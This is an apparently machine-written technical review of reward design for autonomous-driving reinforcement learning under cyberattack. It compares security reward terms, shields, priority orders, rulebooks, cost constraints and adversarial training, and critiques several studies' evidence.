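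The growing deviation is weak evidence of worse driving because the early figure is a poor baseline. A car whose episode ends after 11 metres has little time to drift and may never reach a bend. Moradi and colleagues suggest that sharp turns and responses to attacks cause the spikes. Both explanations are plausible, but the curves combine attacked and clean episodes, so they cannot separate the two.

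For the same reason, the curves provide little evidence about security. Four fifths of the episodes should have contained no attack, and any PPO agent that learns to drive will travel further as it trains. The total reward per episode also rose, from about 200 to almost 1,800, but this total includes the driving reward.

Even the scale of that total is hard to interpret, because the study gives neither the step length nor the rule for combining the driving terms. In its general formula, the weights add up to 1, and no term gives more than 1 point per step. If the driving terms are multiplied, a total of 1,800 takes at least 1,800 steps, or 90 per second in a 20-second episode. If they are added, 30 steps per second could be enough. Another team therefore could not reproduce the balance between driving and security from the text alone.

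Moradi and colleagues report their strongest results only in the conclusion. They say that over more than 1,200 urban and highway trials, the agent cut the collision rate by 38% and kept 92% of its planned functionality during attacks. They also say it beat both an agent trained only for safety and a fixed set of security rules on every measure, but they give no results for either comparison. The experiments section describes tests only in Town 2.

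How convincing a 38% reduction is depends on the number of collisions. Suppose two agents each faced 240 attacked episodes, a fifth of 1,200. A fall from 24 collisions to 15 could easily be chance, while a fall from 72 to 45 would be fairly strong evidence. We can't tell from the conclusion which example is closer to the actual counts, or which of the two comparisons produced the 38%.

The reward also makes a fall in collisions harder to explain, because its listed terms score only position, direction and speed, even though the introduction and conclusion both mention avoiding crashes as part of the safety reward. A crash may still have reduced the agent's future reward by ending the episode or holding the car still, but the study doesn't list collisions among the conditions that end an episode. The study is therefore a useful example of how to write a security term, but weak evidence that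 this one makes a car safer.

### Measuring the cost of needless mitigation

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the harm false alarms do. Its system, RAIL, drives in the MetaDrive simulator, and a human can take over at any time. RAIL calculates a risk score from three cues: a mismatch between planned and actual steering, a short time-to-collision, and LiDAR readings that don't resemble clean data. When the score is high enough, a *shield* changes the agent's action, for instance by limiting speed or adding braking.

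The change is gradual. If the agent's action is a, the shield's is ã and the shield's authority is α, the car carries out

u = (1 − α)a + αã

With an authority of 0.5, an acceleration command of 0.6 and a shield command of −0.2 combine to 0.2. Blending the commands avoids the sudden switch in Moradi and colleagues' execution gate, where a belief of 0.49 has no effect and a belief of 0.51 halves the throttle.

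A separate learning rule chooses the shield. It receives 1 point if the human does not take over within a set time, minus a small penalty that grows with the difference between the shield's action and the agent's. Unlike the payoffs in the CARLA study, this feedback can be calculated without knowing whether an attack took place, so a system could in principle collect it on a real road with a safety driver. However, it also penalises necessary strong responses.

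Wasif and colleagues tested what happens without the penalty on shield use:

| Result | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached the goal safely | 85% | 74% |
| Average speed | 22.8 km/h | 16.6 km/h |
| Safety violations per episode | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Time steps with uncomfortable acceleration | 0.27% | 0.44% |

Without the penalty, the system used its shields too much. The car drove 27% slower and failed more often, while safety violations hardly changed. This supports a penalty for needless mitigation, such as the −0.5 in the earlier payoff table. It does not show how large the penalty should be, because the researchers compared only the full penalty with none.

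The same tests show how hard it is to separate security from ordinary safety. Removing the time-to-collision cue lowered the success rate from 85% to 67%. Removing the LiDAR cue, which is designed to catch forged readings, lowered it only to 83%. These tests apparently took place in clean conditions, since the full system's results match those of its clean test. They show that watching the distance to obstacles improves driving, but they are little evidence of which cue helps during an attack.

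The risk score itself is not a probability of attack. A real obstacle raises it just as a forged one does, so a driver ahead who brakes hard can trigger the same response as a hacker. Its formula also limits what one cue can do. It gives the cues weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and combines them as

score = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

where each r is a cue between 0 and 1. A shield acts only when the score exceeds 0.3. The steering cue at its maximum, with the others at 0, gives exactly 0.3, so it would need at least a little support from another cue. All three at their maximum give 0.71.

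Wasif and colleagues also tested the system under two attacks, each lasting five seconds out of every 30. One added false steering or acceleration commands of up to half the full range. The other made the LiDAR show a nonexistent object 4 metres ahead. The table compares RAIL with PPO and with HAIM, an earlier method that also learns from a human driver. An attack counts as successful if the car crashes or leaves the road.

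| Method | False commands: reached goal | False commands: attack succeeded | False object: reached goal | False object: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 23% | 62% | 49% | 23% |
| HAIM | 62% | 65% | 77% | 20% |
| RAIL | 68% | 34% | 80% | 11% |

Attacks succeeded about half as often against RAIL as against HAIM, although the two had the same success rate in clean conditions. Human takeovers under false commands also fell, from 74% of attacked episodes with HAIM to 37% with RAIL. The goal rates differ much less, and HAIM's two rates under false commands add up to more than 100%, so they cannot describe the same set of episodes.

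The comparison tests the whole system and cannot isolate the effect of any reward term. RAIL also trains more often on risky moments and human corrections, and its reward penalises violations and takeovers and favours low-risk driving. The false commands also enter before the shield, so the shield can correct them. An attacker who altered commands between the shield and the steering motor would bypass it.

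### Does the reward need a separate security term?

Rewarding a response to an attack is a form of reward shaping. The alternative is to keep the driving reward, include attacks in training and let the agent learn which responses prevent crashes.

The Farama Foundation, which publishes the simulator Highway-Env, uses similar reasoning about following distance. Most of the simulator's environments reward speed and penalise collisions, with no term for keeping a gap. An agent can still learn to keep one, because the car ahead may brake at any moment and a collision would reduce its reward.

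The earlier threshold formula shows when this could work for attacks. As the security weight shrinks towards zero, the threshold approaches Δ ÷ c, where Δ is the driving reward lost by slowing down and c is the driving reward saved if the attack is real. If slowing down loses 0.3 points and saves 0.6 during an attack, the agent should slow down when its belief that an attack is real exceeds 0.5, even without a security term. If slowing down saves less than 0.3 points, the driving reward alone never justifies it.

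Wei and colleagues take this approach. Their reward balances efficiency and safety, and they train the agent against an attacker to make it more robust. They also limit how much the agent's response to a perturbed observation may differ from its response to the true one.

A security term may improve on this approach in two ways. It gives feedback at every step of an attack, while crashes may be too rare for the agent to learn from quickly. It can also make up for harm that the driving reward leaves out, which matters when that reward has no collision penalty. However, the designer must know the right response to an attack in advance, and slowing down is not always right.

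The CARLA study's comparison with a safety-only agent could have tested this directly. For the comparison to be informative, that agent would have to train under the same attacks and receive the same belief. Otherwise it could do worse simply because it had never trained with missing data or could not tell when data were missing.

A year earlier, the same group had published a related study, *Balancing Safety and Security in Autonomous Driving Systems*, with "safety-first prioritization" in the subtitle (IEEE, *2024 Annual Computer Security Applications Conference Workshops*, 2024). Moradi and colleagues describe this study in two incompatible ways. Their comparison table lists a PPO agent in Highway-Env that drives safely and counters cyberattacks, with a reward of several components. The table reports better collision avoidance and threat detection but gives no figures. Their text describes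 a tool that generates test scenarios with a single objective, which closely matches their description of a different team's work.

The table fits the study's title better. Highway-Env's usual reward has no term for attacks, so the researchers would have had to add one. Neither description explains how they put safety first. They could have given safety a larger weight or ranked it strictly above security.

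## Using priorities or constraints in place of fixed weights

Enough progress can outweigh safety, however large the fixed weight on safety is. A *priority order* prevents this by ranking the objectives, so that a lower one counts only when options tie on all the higher ones. Researchers also call this a *lexicographic* order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

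### Four ways to deal with a parked van

Suppose a van blocks part of a narrow street. The car ranks collision avoidance first, clearance second and progress third, and has four possible manoeuvres (the figures are invented):

| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Gap to the van | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 0% | 1.52 m | 0 m |
| Pass slowly | 0% | 1.50 m | 12 m |
| Pass at normal speed | 0% | 0.90 m | 30 m |
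| Swing into the oncoming lane | 2% | 2.50 m | 30 m |

Under a strict order, the objectives work like a series of filters:

1. Collision avoidance removes the swing into the oncoming lane.
2. Clearance keeps only the manoeuvre with the widest remaining gap, which is stopping.
3. Progress has nothing left to decide.

If a strict order ranks clearance above progress, progress counts only when the options are tied on clearance. A car behind a van would therefore give up 12 metres of progress for 2 centimetres of clearance. It would face the same choice at the next step, so it would stay behind the van for as long as the van is there. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that two continuous scores are very unlikely to be equal, so progress would hardly ever count.

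The usual remedy is a *tolerance*, which treats near-ties as ties. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres on clearance, stopping and passing slowly count as equal, so the car passes slowly because that makes more progress. With a tolerance of 1 metre, passing at normal speed also counts as equal, and the car drives past at that speed with a gap of 90 centimetres. The designer still has to decide how much clearance to give up for progress, as with a weight.

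Tolerances can also interact badly. If the designer treats collision risks within 2 percentage points as equal and keeps the 0.1-metre tolerance on clearance, all four manoeuvres pass the first filter. The car then swings into the oncoming lane, which is the most dangerous manoeuvre, because that leaves the widest gap to the van.

An alternative is a fixed threshold, such as treating any gap of at least 1 metre as good enough. The car then passes slowly, even if it could also reverse. With the 0.1-metre tolerance, a car that could reverse would back away from the van to get the widest gap. Thresholds also make exact ties common, because every manoeuvre that meets the threshold gets the same score. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compared two planning methods that followed the same order of five rules in 150 driving scenarios. Both methods satisfied all five rules in most scenarios, and their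 results were practically tied in 117.

### Ranking estimates of the future

A driving agent has to rank actions by their later effects, which it can only estimate. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the filters to DQN. Their agent drove through a junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator, with nine actions for changing speed or lane. It had four objectives, in this order:

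1. **Valid lane changes.** A fixed rule removes lane changes inside the junction or into a lane that does not exist.
2. **Safety.** The agent loses 1 point for a collision, or when the time-to-collision is below three seconds and falling.
3. **Traffic rules.** The agent loses 1 point for failing to give way, 0.02 for not going when it has priority, and up to 1 for being in the wrong lane.
4. **Comfort and speed.** A fixed rule prefers accelerating up to the speed limit, without extreme actions or needless lane changes.

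Separate networks estimate the safety return and the traffic-rule return of each action. An action passes a filter if

estimated return ≥ best estimate among the remaining actions − tolerance

The tolerance in training was 0.2. If the safety estimates are −0.05 for braking, −0.15 for holding speed and −0.60 for accelerating, braking and holding speed pass, and the agent chooses between them based on the traffic rules.

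Li and Czarnecki preferred this to an older method that caps the estimates at a fixed threshold, because a network's estimates are often inaccurate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of −0.5, their formula implies that an error of just over 0.005 can make a safe action look unsafe.

The tolerance has its own weakness because small losses add up. Li and Czarnecki prove that the return on an objective falls short of the best available by at most the tolerance divided by (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For a tolerance of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 20 points. A collision loses only 1 point, so the bound rules out very little.

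*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani, 2021) uses a proportional tolerance for a car among pedestrians. An action passes the safety filter if its estimate is at least a set fraction of the best one. With a fraction of 0.9 and a best estimate of 10, any action with an estimate of at least 9 passes. But if the safety reward consists only of penalties, the best estimate might be −10. The threshold is then −9, which no other action can reach, so the order becomes strict again.

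Li and Czarnecki tested three agents on 1,000 random episodes at the junction:

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to give way | Wrong lane for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Priority order | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Priority order, with a safety estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The last agent did about as well on a ring road it had never seen, with collisions in 3.5% of episodes. The weighted-sum agent briefly had a lower collision rate during training, but videos showed that it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait for all the traffic to clear.

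This was encouraging early evidence for priorities, but the comparison was uneven. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the safety tolerance by hand before the test. They also tried several sets of weights for the weighted sum without finding a much better one, but they acknowledge that a good set might exist. The best agent still crashed about once in 28 episodes, and the fall from 10.9% to 3.6% came from the separate estimates for each vehicle, which are unrelated to the priority order.

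### Rulebooks

With a single ranking, the designer must decide whether, for example, staying in lane matters more than keeping clear of obstacles. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described a more flexible system they developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In this system, a *rule* measures how badly a planned path violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a rule can also score comfort, efficiency or a user's preferences.

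A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a partial ranking. One rule can rank above another, two can have equal rank, or the rulebook can leave their order open. A path is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on one rule, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues give an example with four paths around an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
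|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

In this rulebook, not being blocked ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with no order set between them. Path a is the worst because it is blocked, and c is better than d because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank b against c, but a country could later add its own priority, which would favor b if lane keeping ranked above clearance and c if clearance ranked higher.

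Censi and colleagues allow the designer to merge rules of equal rank with a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a weighted sum corresponds to a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank, and a lexicographic order to one in which every rule ranks above or below every other. A designer can therefore use weights where trade-offs are acceptable and priorities elsewhere.

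A priority order can also encode a contested judgement. In another example, a car that cannot stop must hit either an object in its lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the object. With only these two rules, it would make the same choice even if swerving caused only a scrape and hitting the object was fatal.

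### A driving agent with five ranked objectives

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) used a rulebook to train a driving agent in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Their rulebook ranks safety (no collisions and no leaving the road) first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. They warn that a strict order would be brittle because value estimates are noisy and fluctuate during training. For example, an agent might stand still for a negligible gain in clearance.

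Their agent estimates a whole distribution of possible returns for each action and objective. It does this through *quantiles*, such as the return that the agent would fall below 10% of the time. The comparison has four steps:

1. Put the estimates for an objective on a common scale by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread.
2. Build an ideal profile from the best value that any action reaches at each quantile.
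3. Score each action by its average shortfall from this profile.
4. Treat two actions as equal if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε, and let the next objective decide.

Suppose braking has values of −0.2, −0.1 and 0 at three quantiles, and driving on has −1, 0 and 0. The ideal profile is −0.2, 0 and 0. Braking falls short of it by 0.033 on average and driving on by 0.267, so they differ by 0.233. If ε is 0.2, the agent brakes because the difference exceeds ε. If ε is 0.4, the two actions count as equally safe, and the agent may drive on if a lower-priority objective favours it.

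Abouelazm and colleagues' formula reduces to a comparison of averages, although they present it as a comparison of whole distributions. The ideal profile is never below an action's own values, so the average shortfall is the ideal's average minus the action's average. The ideal's average cancels out when the agent compares two actions. In the example, the actions' averages are −0.1 and −0.333, which also differ by 0.233. A rare disaster therefore counts only as much as it lowers the average.

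If the scaling uses only the estimates for the current situation, a difference of a few centimetres could exceed ε whenever all those estimates are close together. The tolerance would then give little protection against standing still.

The set-up was much the same as in the group's earlier test of a risk term, with three unseen CARLA junctions for testing. The researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds (starting values for the random choices in training) and tested every trained agent three times. These are the average results at the highest traffic density:

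| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% | 53.8% | 2.6% |
| Weighted sum, larger ensemble network | 49.8% | 48.5% | 1.5% |
| Separate estimates, averaged without an order | 39.1% | 60.4% | 0.4% |
| Priority order, ε = 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| Priority order, ε = 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| ε = 0.2, order used only when choosing actions | 61.2% | 33.5% | 1.3% |
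| ε = 0.2, no order between risk and lane keeping | 64.2% | 34.3% | 1.4% |

The weighted sums used the weights by level of importance described earlier. With ε at 0.2, the priority order also had a higher success rate than the weighted sum in lighter traffic, at 81.6% against 73.7% at half density and 67.9% against 51.3% at three-quarters. Its success rate also varied less at full density, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points compared with 17.7 for the weighted sum. Three seeds are few for such a variable baseline, but the priority order did better at every density.

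The results depended mostly on the tolerance, ε. With ε at 0.4, the priority order barely beat the weighted sum at full density and did worse than the ensemble. The lowest value tested was 0.2, which did not make the car too cautious, since only about 0.3% of episodes ended without an arrival, a collision or a departure from the road. The results do not show at what lower value this would start to happen.

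Using the order during training raised both the success rate and the collision rate, but both changes were small compared with the variation between runs. Using it mattered more in the version that did not rank risk and lane keeping against each other. When trained without the order, that version reached the goal in only 50.3% of episodes.

Other ways of comparing actions did worse. With an ε of 0.4, an agent that judged actions by their worst outcomes succeeded in 22.4% of episodes and one that penalised variable outcomes succeeded in 36.5%, compared with 45.5% for the more successful method at the same ε. Since that method effectively compares averages, these results do not show that using the whole distribution helps.

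Abouelazm and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a priority order can beat a weighted sum in driving, but their agent still crashed in more than a third of episodes in heavy traffic. They did not test it against attacks.

### Setting a limit on cost

A designer can also set a limit on danger and let the agent maximise everything else within it. The formal model is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost to the usual reward. The aim is to

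maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

where J is the expected return of policy π, D is its expected total cost and η is the limit. The most common method uses a *constraint multiplier* λ, a weight on the cost that training adjusts until the cost stays under the limit. The agent learns from reward − λ × cost, and after each round of training the multiplier changes:

new λ = λ + step size × (measured cost − limit), but never below 0

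Suppose each near miss costs 1, the limit is an average of 0.5 near misses per drive, the step size is 4 and λ starts at 2. Here are three invented rounds:

| Round | λ during the round | Near misses per drive | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 + 4 × 1.0 = 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 6.0 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.8 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 6.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 6.0 |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. In each round, though, the agent maximises a weighted sum.

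The multiplier can therefore miss the same policies as a fixed weight. In the earlier example, policy A scored 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for progress, C scored 0.2 and 0.9, and B scored 0.5 on both. Suppose the designer requires a safety score of at least 0.5. B meets this requirement on every drive, but no value of the multiplier λ makes it the best policy. If λ is below 1, C is best, so safety is too low and λ rises. Once λ passes 1, A is best, so safety is higher than required and λ falls. If training finds the best policy each time, it keeps switching between A and C, and the final policy depends on when training stops.

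Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that a more general cause of oscillation is that the usual multiplier update responds only to the sum of past violations. In the second round above, for example, the cost had already halved, but λ continued to rise because the cost was still over the limit. Stooke et al. add two terms to the update, one for the current violation and one for how fast the cost is changing, and this damped the oscillations in their tests.

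*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) discusses the simpler remedy of resetting the multiplier to zero once the cost is below the limit. This requires knowing exactly when the cost falls below the limit, which a sample of random drives cannot show.

These methods still need careful tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested Stooke and colleagues' correction on a task with several constraints, and only a narrow range of settings kept the costs fairly stable near their limits. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compared a new method with two standard multiplier methods on lane changes, overtaking and junctions. The multipliers grew quickly after safety violations, which destabilised training and led to erratic driving. The study used only one random seed, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

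### Can a designer reuse the weight that training finds?

In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first trained an agent in MetaDrive with a priority order, using a method that enforces the order through multipliers. The weight on safety rose during training and settled at about 5.7 in all three runs, with the weight on the driving task fixed at 1. They then trained agents from scratch on an ordinary weighted sum with a safety weight of 5.7.

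The original agents reached the goal in 98.7% of episodes. The new ones never crashed, but they drove at about 7.5 km/h and never reached the goal in the time allowed.

The weight probably did not cause the slow driving. The safety reward gives points for staying in the centre of the right-hand lane and subtracts points for driving below 20 km/h. Based on the published averages, the slow agents earned about 0.09 safety points per step and the original ones about 0.3. The original policy would therefore have scored higher under the new reward too, so training seems to have stopped at a poor policy, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also suspect.

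One possible reason is that the new agents trained with the full weight from the start, while the original agents learned as the weight was still rising. A crash subtracts 2,000 safety points, or 11,400 after weighting, which can teach an untrained agent to drive very slowly. However, agents trained with the same fixed weight on a different and more complex road reached the goal in 98% of episodes. The experiment is small and is presented as work in progress, but it suggests that a multiplier's gradual rise may matter as well as its final value.

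### Someone still has to choose the limit

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained an agent in MetaDrive on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and compared three limits on its cost. The agent's reward has the separate collision penalties for vehicles and pedestrians described earlier. Its cost combines the average risk to everyone on the road, the inequality of that risk and the worst possible harm. The designer has to weight these three parts, so the constraint itself contains a weighted sum.

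The researchers tested the agents on 75 new scenes. This table shows the average risk to other road users, based on the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause:

| Constrained agent | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Without memory of earlier observations | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Without extra training on risky moments | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |

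An agent that applied the same cost as a fixed penalty scored 0.158, and one without the cost scored 0.398. Tightening the limit made the complete agent safer, as intended. But the two incomplete agents did no better overall than the fixed-penalty agent, so the constraint alone does not explain the improvement. The results also varied widely between scenes.

A limit of 0.6 has no obvious meaning to a regulator or passenger. A limit in crashes per kilometre would be easier to discuss but harder to train with. For drives of one kilometre, the human crash rate in San Francisco gives a limit of about 0.00004 crashes per drive. An agent that crashes ten times as often would still have a 67% chance of completing 1,000 drives without a crash, so most updates would lower the multiplier even though the agent far exceeds the limit.

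A limit on the average also does little to limit near misses on any one drive, as with the earlier mixture of A and C. An average of 0.5 near misses per drive could mean one near miss on every second drive or five on every tenth.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two alternatives. One gives each situation its own multiplier, so that safe moments cannot offset dangerous ones. The limit still applies to expected cost, so a single drive can exceed it by chance. The other is a *safety layer*, which replaces the agent's action with the closest one whose predicted cost is under the limit. It checks every action but depends on accurate predictions. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, focus training on extreme costs and report a lower probability of violations than with methods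 that limit the average cost.

### As safe as possible, then as good as possible

*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MaxSafe, which first minimises the probability of an unsafe event and then maximises the return among the safest policies, so the designer doesn't have to choose a limit. The agent learns which actions to exclude in each state. In larger problems, MaxSafe assigns very low values to unsafe actions, which strongly discourages the agent from choosing them. Because unsafe events are rare, training also replays the experiences that are most informative about safety.

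Fan and colleagues report near-maximal safety and an optimal balance between reward and safety in several driving and control tasks. Their theoretical guarantee covers learning the exclusions, while the low values are an approximation used for larger problems.

MaxSafe has an advantage when every option is dangerous, as could happen during an attack. If no policy can meet a cost limit, the multiplier keeps growing, whereas MaxSafe still looks for the least dangerous policy. But MaxSafe also gives safety strict priority. If waiting at a junction carries no risk and crossing has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the safest policy is to wait forever. The designer can prevent this by counting a long wait as unsafe, but must then decide how long is too long.

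### Where a security objective could stand

If a security objective had the highest priority, the car would respond to every suspected attack, even on ice or with a lorry close behind. An attacker could then stop cars just by triggering alarms.

A security objective ranked just below safety would determine the choice between actions that appear about equally safe. This works only if the attacker has not corrupted the safety estimates. If forged LiDAR data show a nonexistent obstacle, as in the attack on RAIL, the safety objective might rule out every action except hard braking, and the security objective would then have no effect.

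Censi and colleagues argue that safety rules at the top of a rulebook keep the car safe even if it learns lower-ranked preferences, such as how much clearance local drivers expect, from adversarial data. Their argument does not cover forged sensor readings, because the car uses those readings to judge whether it is obeying the safety rules. Abouelazm and colleagues plan to use radio messages from outside the car to help judge whether it obeys traffic lights, which would give attackers another way to influence a ranked objective.

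The designer could instead build the agent's belief into its safety estimate:

risk = belief × risk if the data are forged + (1 − belief) × risk if they are genuine

Suppose driving on has a collision risk of 0.1% with genuine data and 5% with forged data, while slowing down gently has a risk of 0.5% in both cases. Slowing down is safer whenever the agent's estimated probability that the data is forged is above about 8%. Safety remains the top priority, and the priority order needs no separate security objective. However, the collision risks and the probability of forgery are hard to estimate well enough.

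A constraint also needs care, because a limit on average collisions can allow frequent crashes under attack. Suppose a fifth of training drives contain an attack and the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per drive. A car that never crashes in clean conditions but crashes in half of the attacked drives meets this limit exactly. A separate limit for attacked drives would prevent this but add a second multiplier to tune.

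Priority filters may also be easy for an attacker to exploit. In the van example, with a tolerance of 0.1 metres, the filter keeps the option of passing slowly because its gap is only 2 centimetres narrower than the gap for stopping. If an attacker makes the passing gap look 9 centimetres narrower than it is, the filter removes that option and the car stays behind the van. With a fixed threshold of 1 metre, the attacker would have to distort the gap by more than 50 centimetres, although a gap already close to the threshold would be just as easy to exploit.

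## Training against an attacker, and how the reward choice changes behaviour

A designer can also leave the driving reward alone and change what the agent trains against. In *adversarial training*, a second program plays the attacker while the agent learns to drive. Usually, the agent trains against a fixed attacker, then the attacker trains against a fixed agent, and the cycle repeats.

The attacker also learns, so the designer has to write a second reward, which determines which failures the agent meets in training. In a *zero-sum game*, the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so the attacker gains whenever the agent loses reward, whether the car crashes or arrives late. In a *general-sum game*, the two rewards need not be opposites, so the designer can reward the attacker only for crashes. Demontis and colleagues include lowering the agent's return and forcing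 it into a chosen state among an attacker's possible aims.

### Too close or too far apart

Ferdowsi and colleagues built a zero-sum game around car following in 2018. The car estimates the speed of the vehicle ahead from four sources and takes a weighted average:

estimated speed = w₁ × camera + w₂ × radar + w₃ × radio report from the vehicle ahead + w₄ × roadside sensor

The weights add up to 1, and choosing them is the car's only move. (They combine sensor readings, not reward terms.) The attacker can shift each reading by a limited amount, between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second depending on the source. Both scores depend on

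(actual gap − best gap)²

which the car tries to lower and the attacker tries to raise.

In one simulation, the attacker could alter only the radio report, which is normally the most accurate source. The car learned to rely more on the other three sources, and after 100 seconds the attacker could no longer push it away from the best gap. When the attacker could alter all four sources, the error in the gap grew to about 10 metres. The error was even larger with a Kalman filter, a standard way of combining noisy measurements, which accounted for ordinary noise but not for an attacker.

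The formula squares the error in the gap, so a gap that is too short scores the same as one that is too long by the same amount. If the car is travelling at 12 metres per second and the best gap is 29 metres, the attacker scores 100 points for a gap of either 19 or 39 metres. The 19-metre gap leaves about 1.2 seconds to react, while the 39-metre gap only holds up traffic. Ferdowsi and colleagues intended this symmetry, but it means an attacker trained on this score gets no extra reward for causing the dangerous error.

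### Scoring the attacker only for crashes

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, object to zero-sum training for this reason. (This is a different group from the one behind MaxSafe.) They argue that a zero-sum attacker may spend its effort on making the ride slow or uncomfortable. Their agent has one of the simplest rewards in this literature:

r = v ÷ 15 − c

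Here v is the speed in metres per second, 15 is the maximum speed, and c is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The attacker's reward is just c.

The attacker's reward can change which attack it chooses. In an invented example, a car has 20 steps left. Without an attack, it would drive at 12 metres per second and earn 0.8 points per step. One attack makes it crash on the tenth step, so it earns 8 points and loses 1 for the crash, leaving 7. Another makes it stand still for all 20 steps, so it earns nothing. A zero-sum attacker chooses the second attack because it leaves the car with fewer points. An attacker rewarded only for crashes chooses the first.

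In a zero-sum game, the collision weight affects the attacker's choice as well as the driver's behaviour. If the penalty for a crash were 20 points, a crash would leave the agent with −12, and both attackers would choose to cause one. A limited attack budget can also make a crash the zero-sum attacker's better option. If it could act at only five steps and the car then drove on normally, stopping the car would reduce the agent's reward by 4 points, while a crash would reduce it by 9. The objection to zero-sum training is strongest when the collision weight is small and the attacker can act at every step.

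Fan and colleagues let their attacker act at every step of an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic in the SUMO simulator. They also put two constraints on the agent, each with its own multiplier. When there is no attack, the agent should choose actions that the attacker's network rates as unlikely to lead to a crash. Its action should also change little when the attacker perturbs the observation.

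The new agent completed 74.5% of its turns with ε at 0.03 and 87.2% with ε at 0.05. DARRL, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, also trains against an attacker and completed 57.3% and 68.2% at the same two values. In clean conditions, the new agent completed every turn and drove 4% slower than an ordinary PPO agent.

Oddly, both methods did better against the larger perturbation. The attacker is also trained, so one training run may have produced a better attacker than another. ε sets only the maximum strength of an attack, and a given attacker may fall well short of it.

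With ε at 0.03, the agent trained with TD3, another standard learning algorithm, completed 3% of turns and crashed in 45%, so about half the episodes ended with neither an arrival nor a crash. Its average speed fell from 13.0 to 8.2 metres per second. An attacker rewarded only for crashes can evidently also stall a car as a side effect. The TD3 agent was one of the steadiest when the researchers made small changes to single observations, so doing well on that test does not guarantee that an agent will withstand a series of attacks.

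Fan and colleagues compare their method with others that differ from it in several ways. Their results can't show that the general-sum attacker caused the improvement, because they do not train the same agent against a zero-sum attacker.

### The case for attacking the whole reward

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues for the opposite choice and presents ADV-0, a zero-sum method in which the attacker controls another vehicle instead of the car's sensor data. The attacking vehicle might cut in or brake suddenly, but a model of normal traffic keeps its behaviour plausible. The paper argues that an attacker trained only on collisions misses other failures, such as leaving the road or stalling at a junction, so the agent learns to avoid one kind of crash but stays weak elsewhere.

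The agent drives recorded traffic scenes in MetaDrive. It earns a point per metre of progress, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for arriving, and loses 10 for a crash or for leaving the road. The researchers tested several ways of choosing the attacking vehicle's path:

| How they chose the attack | The car crashed | Other failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random from normal traffic | 31% | 7% |
| Collisions only | 57% | 8% |
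| Lowest estimated reward for the agent | 51% | 21% |

An attacker that targeted the whole reward caused slightly fewer crashes than one that targeted only collisions, but far more failures of other kinds. Training against it also produced better agents. They crashed in 27% of tests when the attacker used in training considered only collisions, 25.4% when it also considered progress, and 24% when it used the full estimate of the reward. The largest difference, 3 percentage points, is not much more than the typical variation between training runs, so this is modest evidence. The comparison is still closer to a direct test of the attacker's objective than anything in the left-turn study.

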